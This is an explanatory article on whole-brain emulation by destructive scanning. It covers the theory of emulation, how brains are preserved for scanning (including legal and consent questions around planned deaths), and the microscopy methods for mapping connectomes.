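# Whole-brain emulation by destructive scanning, and the proposal to send uploaded minds to the stars

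## What whole-brain emulation is and how large the task is

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to see how its cells connect, work out from the scan how those cells influence one another, and run the result as a program that behaves as the original brain would have. An emulation of a particular person's brain is called an uploaded mind, or an upload. Nobody has yet fully emulated any brain, not even a worm's. The scanning methods that can show individual connections between nerve cells also destroy the tissue, so a person could not survive the scan. Some advocates propose sending uploaded minds, rather than human bodies, to other stars aboard spacecraft.

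### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what its processor and memory do, so that old software can run on new hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the term to brains. It calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outward behavior, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

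They also put the distinction in symbols. Suppose a brain has a state x at each moment, takes in inputs I and produces outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that carries the brain from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the model's states are paired with the brain's. Chaos is a problem for the strict version of this definition. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge, and no model could track a real brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard,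 which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would still drift away from the original, but only in ways that the original might have drifted by itself.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model, a program that learns to predict text, could be trained on everything one person wrote in a diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions and might do a convincing impression. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so it doesn't contain enough information to identify the writer's brain, however clever the language model. Sandberg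 and Bostrom make a similar point about recording a whole life on camera. The recording would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, whereas a brain has at least 10¹⁴ connection strengths, scattered among some 10²² possible pairings of neurons.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a long fibre called the axon. When enough input arrives, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane passes a threshold and the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. At the far end, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Human neurons recorded during brain surgery and similar treatment often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and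 some fire much faster during a task. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of neurons respond. Connections also strengthen, weaken, form and disappear with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think it underlies learning.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. As of September 2025, only worms and fruit flies had complete connectomes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons in its whole body, and an adult fruit fly's brain has 130,000 to 140,000. Scientists also hope to map the brains of mice, which have 63 to 70 million neurons, and humans, which have about 86 billion. By volume, the mouse brain is about 5,000 times as large as the fly's, and the human brain is about 3,000 times as large as the mouse's.

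The often-repeated figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it seems. For half a century neuroscientists said 100 billion, until Suzana Herculano-Houzel devised a new way of counting, as she describes in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018). Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the available studies cannot justify 86 billion either, and puts the range at 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the count against criticism of its small samples and its method. The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because the estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

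The number of synapses matters more, because simulating them takes most of the computation in running a model. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole human brain. The most precise count is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) alone, so the bottom of that range looks too low.

### What counts as a minimal emulation

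Researchers have used "whole brain" loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues define a whole-brain model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cortex. The rest of the brain, including the brainstem, which keeps the body breathing, has fewer than one billion, so a model could omit all of it and still meet the definition.

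Coverage is one of seven dimensions on which Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model. They use the grades to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation. Each scale starts from pure simulation, as follows.

| Dimension | Pure simulation | Emulation end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Invented or random | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
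| Coverage | A small circuit | The whole brain, then the whole body |
| Cell types | One kind of neuron | Many kinds, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Connections that change, grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Simple units that do not fire | Neurons split into compartments, each with its own state |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
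| Time resolution | None, or just "before" and "after" | Microseconds or finer |

*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by the project's leader, Schons, gives a plainer list of what any viable emulation must include: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate modelling of neural activity based on these components, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all of these.

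A model from Fudan University in China shows why coverage alone is not enough. The researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer, about as many as a human brain has and well above the 90% threshold. But they estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of one author's living brain, in blocks three millimetres on a side, which hold more than a million neurons each on average. By the definitions above, the model is a simulation rather than an emulation.

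An emulation that meets the minimum can still be inaccurate, because it could have every required part but have all the connection strengths wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate matter, measured by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain.

An accurate emulation also would not have to be a copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of one individual. Only the second kind could count as an uploaded mind for someone who hopes to be uploaded. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals or people to build them.

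### How much detail to copy

The most important part of the definition is the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at their 2007 workshop. The counts are their order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain, based on the older figure of 100 billion neurons.

| Level | What the model tracks | Items to track |
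|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Abstract information processing, as in early AI | Perhaps 100 to 1,000 |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 10⁷ |
| 3. Network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their firing and their synapses | 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels (pores in the membrane) in each part of a cell | 10¹⁶ |
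| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules, including the chemicals that cross synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10¹⁹ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10²⁰ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell the proteins sit | 10²¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule's position and motion | 10²⁵ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 10²⁶ |

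The chosen level of detail determines how sharp the images must be, how much data must be stored, and how fast the computer must run. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing load by ten million. The choice can also change the kind of scan needed. Electron microscopy, the standard way to see synapses, shows the shapes of cells well but reveals little about which molecules they contain, so a level 6 emulation would need another source of data.

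Moving up the table reduces the number of facts a modeller needs but increases how much they must understand. At level 10 the physics of molecules is well understood, but the modeller would need a colossal number of simple facts, such as what each molecule is and where it sits. At level 1 the modeller would need few facts but would have to know how thought works. The middle levels are attractive because they might avoid both problems. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that one can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, given a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Intelligence would then emerge in the copy for whatever reason it emerges in the original.

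Whole-brain emulation can work only if there is a level below which the details stop mattering, a condition physicists call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, since one can predict what a chip will calculate from its logic without following the electric currents. Turbulent fluids don't, because predicting the large eddies requires accounting for the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains are like turbulence in this respect, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

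In an informal poll, most workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two thought a more abstract model might be enough, and two others suspected the first emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that level 6 or lower was probably necessary for everything that neurons compute. A poll of a few invited specialists is weak evidence, but nothing stronger has replaced it. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of biological detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

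### Why the scan destroys the brain

Levels 4 to 6 all require seeing single synapses. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the workshop's consensus was that a scan would need to resolve 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can do this, but only on a thin slice or an exposed surface. So technicians first fix the brain with chemicals that lock its structure in place and make revival impossible. They then cut it into sections, often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one.

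Hospital scanners leave the patient unharmed because they work at a far coarser scale. Functional MRI follows changes in blood flow, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the summed electrical activity of very many cells through the scalp; neither can pick out one neuron. Better machines would not overcome this limit. Sandberg and Bostrom considered ways to image synapses through an intact living head and found obstacles to each. Light does not pass cleanly through 150 millimetres of tissue, and X-rays strong enough to image synapses would injure it. That leaves MRI, but the random motion of water molecules blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of a thin axon. The brain also moves with each heartbeat, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats.

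They also considered more exotic methods, such as placing a trillion microscopic machines among the neurons to send out data from inside the brain. The fibres to carry the data out would take up about 30 cubic centimetres, roughly 41% of the volume of blood normally in the brain. They judged the prospects for non-destructive scanning poor, and nothing in the 2025 survey changes that conclusion.

### From *Mind Children* to the roadmap

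Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. It then appeared mostly in science fiction until the roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a technical version in *Mind Children* (1988), in which software takes over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle produced what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis. Merkle described how banks of electron microscopes might image a whole brain in parallel, and predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's wiring was "only a few decades away". By 2025 the largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

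In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked how workers who could be copied would affect an economy. The 2007 Oxford workshop brought together specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology, and led to the roadmap a year later. The roadmap sets aside consciousness and personal identity to concentrate on the engineering.

Bernal linked the idea to space early on, imagining that people might one day become "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation". The modern argument is that an upload could travel in a far lighter ship, because it would need a computer and a power supply instead of the air, food, shielding and living space that a human crew needs for a voyage that could outlast them. A mind in the form of data might even travel as a signal, if a machine at the other end could receive it.

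## Preserving a brain so that it can be scanned

Destructive scanning is slow. Scientists took seven years to map one small part of a mouse brain, according to Clark's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026), which reproduces a *New Scientist* article. Brain tissue starts to digest itself within minutes of losing its blood supply, so technicians have to halt the decay before any scan. Because nobody can yet emulate a human brain, anyone hoping to be uploaded would also need the tissue to last for decades or centuries.

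Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, has described preserving a brain as "not that difficult" and revival as "insanely, insanely difficult" (quoted in the foundation's *BPF in the News*). Laboratory results from animals support his claim about preservation, but results from human brains are much worse so far.

### What happens when the blood stops

Neurons constantly use energy to keep sodium, calcium and other ions on the correct sides of their membranes. When the heart stops, they run out of fuel and the ion gradients collapse, according to *Neuroprognostication After Extracorporeal Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2026 medical review. The neurons then release large amounts of glutamate, a signalling chemical that excites their neighbours, and calcium floods in and injures the cells. Even a short cardiac arrest can start irreversible damage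 in the cortex.

Dead cells can still be scanned if their membranes and synapses stay in place. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers who favour offering preservation now, reports that these structures take hours to days to break down, and longer in a refrigerated body.

The blood vessels fail sooner, and technicians need them for perfusion, which carries preservatives into the brain's interior. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) attributes the failure to blockages inside the vessels, swelling in the cells around them, contraction of cells in the vessel walls, and finally breakdown of the walls. Tissue around a closed capillary gets no preservative.

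Technicians can instead take the brain out and soak it, as many brain banks do. But the fluid takes four times as long to reach twice as deep. Soaking a whole human brain can take weeks or months, and the centre may decay in the meantime.

### Fixing the tissue, then storing it

The usual fixatives are aldehydes, a family of small reactive molecules. Glutaraldehyde has a reactive group at each end, so one molecule can bond two proteins together. Within minutes it links most of a cell's proteins into a mesh, and the watery interior sets into a gel. This kills the cell, and nobody knows how to undo the links, but emulation needs only a structure that can be read.

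McKenzie and colleagues conclude that glutaraldehyde by itself washes few large molecules out of the tissue. However, it can bend proteins out of their natural shapes. Flushing the vessels also disturbs the distribution of ions and other small molecules, so the brain's electrical state at the moment of death is lost.

Fixed tissue still changes slowly, so it needs some form of long-term storage. McKenzie and colleagues compare five methods, two of which skip fixation.

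| Method | What it offers | What it destroys or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing without protection | Halts most chemistry | Ice tears membranes throughout the brain |
| Antifreeze chemicals, then deep cold | Prevents ice if the chemicals reach everywhere | Cells shrink; unproven at fine scale in whole mammal brains |
| Fixation, then preservative fluid | Cheap; keeps cell shapes for decades | Some fats drift or react; other molecules slowly change |
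| Fixation, then resin | Probably stable for very long periods without upkeep | Processing removes many fats; a human brain must first be cut up |
| Fixation, then antifreeze and cold | Has preserved a pig's connectome | Proteins may change shape; storage is costly |

Embedding in resin already works at small scale. A mouse brain that the researcher Mikula fixed and embedded came "extremely close" to the standard for a preservation prize, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. A human brain is thousands of times larger, and nobody has a way to soak thick resin through a whole one.

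Cold storage works by slowing chemical reactions. *Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, gives the rule of thumb that each drop of 10 °C halves their speed. To keep ice from forming, technicians can replace much of the tissue's water with cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals such as ethylene glycol. With enough of them, tissue cooled below about −130 °C vitrifies, or turns to glass without forming crystals. But the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's vessels, lets water out while holding cryoprotectants back, so an unfixed brain shrivels.

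The cryobiologist Greg Fahy and colleagues examined the damage in a 2026 preprint. Their vitrified rabbit brains showed no visible ice damage but had shrunk enough to obscure fine anatomy. They also studied cortex samples from a human donor. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on the preprint, adds that the donor's brain had been short of oxygen for two days before death and then spent three hours in the cold. The cells and synapses were mostly intact but badly dehydrated, and partly diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shape of the cortex's main neurons. It is still unclear whether anyone could trace the wiring through such tissue.

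### Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation and the prizes

In 2015, Aurelia Song and Fahy, working at the company 21st Century Medicine, published a way to avoid the shrinkage, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The method fixes the brain first so that it can withstand the antifreeze. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, together with a detergent that loosens the blood-brain barrier. They then gradually raise the concentration of ethylene glycol and cool the brain until it vitrifies. To examine the brain, they rewarm it and wash out the antifreeze.

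Song and Fahy designed the method to win the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize, which required brains to be storable for at least a century. The judges would use electron microscopy to check whether they could follow each nerve fibre unambiguously from one image to the next, and whether membranes and other cell parts looked as neuroscientists expect. The method won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain.

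The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* acknowledges that the foundation had helped to pay for the experiments, so the strictness of the checks matters. Hayworth watched Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm both brains over three days, and Hayworth put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever they were out of sight. Hayworth also cut and imaged the samples, using a microscope that shaves the surface with an ion beam and photographs each new face, at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who maps connectomes, helped to judge the images and trace neurons through them. The foundation published the images and the raw data.

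The judges saw only small samples from randomly chosen regions, because nobody can image a whole pig brain this finely, and they inferred that the rest was equally well preserved. They also relied on a chemical argument, rather than a test, to accept that the brain could be stored for a century. No one tested whether any memory had survived, and images at this resolution do not show individual molecules. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview* acknowledges that other features of synapses, or the chemical marks that control genes, may matter, and the foundation promises new prizes if they do.

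The prizes also did not show that the method was ready for people. In 2016 many people asked Hayworth whether cryonics companies, which store the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, should offer it immediately. Hayworth flatly said no in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*. Those companies had for years sold a different procedure that had never met even Hayworth's minimal expectations.

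### Preserving human brains

Song began surgery on the prize animals under deep anaesthesia, while their hearts were still beating, so that the pumps could take over smoothly. End-of-life laws do not allow that for a person. Song co-founded the company Nectome and spent years adapting the procedure for use after death.

Nectome's first human results were poor. Its best-preserved brain came from a 46-year-old man with the fatal nerve disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), whose body Song perfused about 90 minutes after death. The tissue around the capillaries had swollen, and some regions had received no fixative. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think anyone could trace the wiring. Song had hoped that preservation could begin up to two hours after death, which would have suited ordinary hospices, but after seeing the damage concluded that it would have to begin within minutes,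 at a death scheduled in advance.

Nectome tested that approach on pigs. The resulting preprint, whose abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, reports brains with traceable wiring and a limit of about 14 minutes between cardiac arrest and the start of blood washout. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Nectome staff, point out in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* that this limit comes from three pigs. One brain was well preserved after 13.8 minutes, and the other two failed after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes.

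Kalfus and colleagues also reviewed 60 studies covering six species, including humans. Longer delays before perfusion clearly made it worse, but the studies showed no consistent sharp cut-off. Some teams got fluid into part of the brain after 30 or even 60 minutes, often with the help of cooling or drugs that raise blood pressure. This gives some hope of a longer window, but partial perfusion is of little use for mapping a connectome, because each unfixed patch interrupts every nerve fibre that crosses it.

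The time available to preserve a brain may also be shorter than it seems if it is counted from when the heart stops. *Characterizing the physiology of circulatory arrest in humans* (2025) reports that in 39 adults studied as they died, blood flow and oxygen in the brain failed before circulation in the rest of the body.

Nectome proposes to store brains at about −35 °C, which is cheaper than vitrifying them. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's estimate, projected from chemistry, that key molecules would degrade by only 0.1% in some 6,000 years. In the longest direct test, a demonstration for a prospective funder, Song kept half of a preserved rat brain at 60 °C for 12 hours, and it looked almost identical to the half kept cold. By the rule that each 10 °C drop in temperature halves reaction speeds, those 12 hours are equivalent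 to about one year at −35 °C.

A German case shows how preservation can go without such planning. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS who chose assisted suicide and asked a university hospital in Erlangen to preserve her brain. She died at home. An independent doctor certified the death, the police and prosecutor released the body, and the autopsy took place 20 hours after she died. Pathologists soaked the brain in fixative for two weeks and examined a small core from the back. They could still make out synapses, but the tissue between the cells was full of bubble-like holes. In two similar cases, delays pushed brain removal past 24 hours after death, and the tissue had visibly begun to dissolve.

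The Erlangen team then immersed the woman's brain in cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, to prepare it for storage at −150 °C. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes a protocol in which cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread evenly through a fixed human brain, and freezing too early left what looked like ice damage. Cryonics organisations such as Alcor, the Cryonics Institute and Tomorrow Biostasis have also performed more procedures since 2019, according to German and colleagues. As of 2024 nobody had published evidence of a whole human brain with its wiring traceable throughout, and neither the German cases nor Nectome's work on pigs provides it.

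### Whether fixed tissue still holds memories

Preserving a brain's wiring helps an upload only if memories are stored in that wiring and the molecules attached to it. McKenzie and colleagues first support this with cases in which memories survived a pause in brain activity. For some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories largely intact. So do some avalanche victims whose hearts have stopped in the cold. Roundworms have kept a learned response after vitrification and rewarming. Long-term memories therefore cannot depend on continuous activity. Short-term memory more likely does, and would probably be lost.

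Another argument that fixation can preserve memories rests on the speed of recall. A person can retrieve an old memory in under a second, using regions that lie centimetres apart, and only electrical signals travelling through the brain's connections are fast enough for that. What someone recalls must therefore depend on how the cells connect and on the channels and receptors that govern each signal. Fixation preserves the connections and holds most proteins in place. Some damage may also be tolerable, since living brains replace their proteins and remodel their synapses while memories persist.

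The weak point in the argument is the step from memory surviving electrical silence to memory surviving fixation. The cooled patients and the worms kept their proteins in working form. So did slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, which recovered their function after vitrification without fixative in a 2026 experiment that the Lifespan Research Institute reported. Fixation crosslinks proteins, bends some of them, and displaces small molecules. If the strength of a synapse depends on the exact shape of certain proteins, a scan of fixed tissue could show every connection and still get many of the strengths wrong.

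Neuroscientists disagree about which molecules a memory needs. McKenzie and colleagues argue that the brain stores much of its molecular information redundantly, so a future analyst might infer a damaged part from what survives around it. That is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it for memory. The decisive test would be to read a known memory out of a fixed animal brain, which no one has yet done reliably.

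### Law and consent

Delay ruins the tissue, so the best preservation requires a planned death. Nectome intends to invite terminally ill people to Oregon, where state law lets doctors prescribe them lethal medication. They would spend a few days there with their families. A doctor independent of the company would prescribe the drugs, the patient would take them, and surgery would begin once the law allowed it. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports ethicists' concern that attaching a commercial service to assisted dying could strain the law's intent and complicate consent.

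Germany permits assisted suicide but classes it as an unnatural death, which must be reported to the police. If the authorities order a forensic autopsy, it would make the brain useless for preservation. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling protects the decision to end one's life, whatever the motive. German and colleagues doubt that it clearly covers someone who dies in order to be preserved, which some ethicists call cryothanasia. They argue that it should, because a law that lets a person choose a death after which the brain rots has no obvious reason to forbid the same death with the brain kept intact. Some advocates say that a person is not dead while the information in the brain remains recoverable. If a court accepted that, the constitutional protection might be even stronger.

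The window could also push people to die sooner. German and colleagues raise this worry about organ donors. They accept that patients may consider assisted death and donation together, but suggest that the death should be formally approved before any medical evaluation or consent for donation. That safeguard would be harder to apply to preservation, because people seeking it may believe they are saving themselves, while organ donors give up time for someone else's benefit. Someone with early dementia would have particular reason to hurry, since the disease destroys more of what they hope to keep each month.

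Patients' consent depends on what they are told. The Erlangen team told its patient that reading out memories or restoring brain function from an archived brain was speculation about the distant future. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, told *New Scientist* that the company may be able to preserve "all the information needed for revival". In a 2025 survey that German and colleagues cite, US physicians' median estimate of the chance that ideal preservation keeps enough information for possible recovery was 25.5%, and 47% called the idea implausible. Patients must also trust the organisation to last. McKenzie and colleagues write that the first cryonics organisations were so badly run that bodies thawed and decomposed.

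German and colleagues propose that hospitals take over the process in a dedicated unit, where patients could die under legal supervision and go straight to an operating theatre for organ donation, brain preservation or both. The law in Germany does not currently allow this. The preservation team could avoid the delay by starting on an unconscious patient whose heart was still beating, as Song did with the prize animals. But the procedure would then kill the patient, and killing on request is a crime in Germany.

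## Slicing and imaging the brain

Once the tissue is fixed, all of it must be imaged finely enough to follow every axon from end to end. Microscopists describe a scan's resolution by the size of its voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, assume that wiring is traceable if each voxel measures less than 18 nanometres on every side, or less than 13 by 13 by 46 nanometres for methods with lower resolution in depth. Electron microscopes meet that standard and have produced every whole-brain connectome so far. Light microscopes now meet it in small samples of swollen tissue, and X-ray imaging comes close.

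### Cutting slices for electron microscopes

Electrons penetrate a few hundred nanometres of tissue at most, so an electron microscope has to image a brain layer by layer. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in osmium or another heavy metal to make cell membranes stand out, then set it in resin. A diamond knife cuts it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, the microscope images each one, and software stacks the images into a volume. Pixels can be as small as 4 nanometres across, but the depth resolution can be no finer than the thickness of a section.

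A transmission electron microscope sends a broad beam through the section onto a camera, capturing a whole tile at once. These microscopes produced the largest mouse dataset, published in 2025. According to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*, the Allen Institute cut one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex into more than 25,000 layers, and the reconstruction contains 523 million synapses. Six second-hand microscopes, rebuilt for about $250,000 each, took six months to image it. They spent much of that time moving the sample between tiles. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* describes a design that steers the beam across nine tiles for each movement of the sample, which tripled the speed to an average of 0.3 billion pixels a second. Four of these machines, at about $500,000 each, could image a cubic millimetre in an estimated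 37 days.

A scanning electron microscope instead sweeps a narrow beam across the section point by point. One beam is slow, so the manufacturer ZEISS sells machines with 61 or 91 beams that scan neighbouring patches together. ZEISS's *Volume EM with Multibeam Array Tomography* shows a square millimetre of a 30-nanometre slice imaged in 6.5 minutes, at 4-nanometre pixels. At that rate, 160 million pixels a second, a cubic millimetre would take about five months. Real projects run slower. The largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy operation, took 326 days to image on a 61-beam machine costing $4 million.

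*BRAIN CONNECTS*, a grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a plan to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in and around the hippocampus. That is ten times the previous volume, but still only a fiftieth of the whole brain. Some of the field's leaders are turning to smaller samples instead. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fruit fly connectome, now wants to image many small samples for researchers who lack the equipment.

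Sections can fold, warp, shrink, tear or stain unevenly, and some get lost. An axon one millimetre long crosses 25,000 sections if each is 40 nanometres thick, and a few missing in a row can interrupt the tracing of every fibre that passes through them. An automated cutter that lays sections on a moving tape can collect about 4,000 a day, each roughly a millimetre square, and would need more than eight years for one mouse brain. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 cutters with wider, 4-millimetre blades could section a mouse brain in two days and a human brain in about 11 years.

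### Milling the surface away

An ion beam can replace the knife, as it did in the microscope that Hayworth used to check the prize-winning preserved brains. Between pictures, a beam of gallium ions removes 5 to 20 nanometres from the face of the tissue block. This method leaves no loose sections that could fold or get lost. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy*, it resolves 10 nanometres or finer in every direction, including depth.

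The drawback is that the gallium beam cannot mill wide samples. It loses energy as it runs along the face of the block, so a wide block wears down unevenly. On runs that go hundreds of micrometres deep, operators have to stop occasionally to flatten the surface. These microscopes also image with a single beam, because multi-beam machines are fast only on wide samples.

Janelia is developing a way around this, using clusters of gas atoms that strike the surface at lower energy and wear away a wide area evenly. In a thesis on building such a system for a whole mouse brain, Kormacheva found that the milling could keep up with a multi-beam microscope while maintaining adequate quality. Other researchers propose using a knife to cut sections up to 10 micrometres thick, which are much easier to handle, and then thinning them with an ion beam between pictures. Because milling destroys each layer,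 a blurred picture can't be retaken as it can with sections kept on tape.

### Swelling the tissue for light microscopes

Light microscopes can supply the molecular detail that electron microscopes miss, because fluorescent labels attach to chosen proteins. But the wave nature of light blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres across and 550 nanometres deep.

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets around this by enlarging the sample. Technicians soak fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel that resembles the absorbent in nappies, and anchor the tissue's proteins to the gel. They use heat and chemicals to break the bonds that hold the tissue together, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart but roughly preserves their arrangement. Routine protocols enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40.

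Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* that light microscope images can be good enough to trace wiring. They used three interlocking gels to expand mouse brain tissue about 16-fold, stained all its protein, and imaged it with a standard microscope at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. To test the images, two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing a fluorescent marker that revealed each one's true path, and they went wrong on one. In a similar test on dendrites, they found 259 of 289 spines, the small knobs where many synapses sit. The same scan also showed proteins on either side of a synapse, which distinguish synapses that excite the next cell from those that inhibit it, and direct electrical junctions between cells, which electron microscopes usually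 miss.

The largest sample was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours. The microscope records 17 million voxels a second, far fewer than a multi-beam machine, but each voxel covers more tissue. At the same pace, a cubic millimetre would take about 285 days, slightly less than the 326 days the $4 million machine took for its human sample.

Light-sheet microscopes could be much faster because they illuminate a whole thin plane of the gel at once. One team used one to scan a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell. After imaging each layer, the team dissolved it with ultraviolet light to reach the next. The scan took ten days. It was sharp enough to reconstruct axons, but not some of the dendrites and synapses, because the team had expanded the tissue only twofold. Collins and colleagues calculate that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough.

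The gels used to expand tissue can stretch unevenly over long distances and tear when handled. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up, and they have no reliable way to do that. Resins that hold tissue firm for a clean cut can stop it from swelling afterwards, and a gel that has already swollen deforms under the blade.

### X-rays without slicing

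X-rays pass through millimetres of tissue, so in principle a machine could image a whole block without cutting it. The obstacle is radiation damage. For a given sample, the dose needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so an image five times as sharp takes 625 times the dose. At high doses, soft tissue in ordinary resin deforms and eventually disintegrates.

Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, raised the limit by embedding mouse brain tissue in a resin developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and cooling it to below −178 °C. They moved a narrow beam across the sample, recorded how the X-rays scattered at each spot, then turned the sample and repeated the scan at different angles. A computer worked out the three-dimensional structure, correcting for the slight deformation the beam still caused. They achieved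 a resolution of 38 nanometres in a sample of 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres.

Bosch and colleagues then milled the same tissue under an electron microscope, which showed that its fine structure was intact and let them check the X-ray images. In a test on a sample scanned at a lower dose, people working from the X-ray images spotted 65% of the small blocks that contained a synapse, and 80% of the blocks they picked contained one. The sharper scan seemed to do better, but the comparison covered only 29 blocks. The tissue survived about four times the dose that gave a resolution of 38 nanometres. By the fourth-power rule, that dose would sharpen the image only to about 26 nanometres.

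These X-ray microscopes need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on the few that exist. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (2025) found that two X-ray techniques gave similar contrast and resolution on the same piece of brain. It concluded that faster detectors and better optics could scale both up by orders of magnitude.

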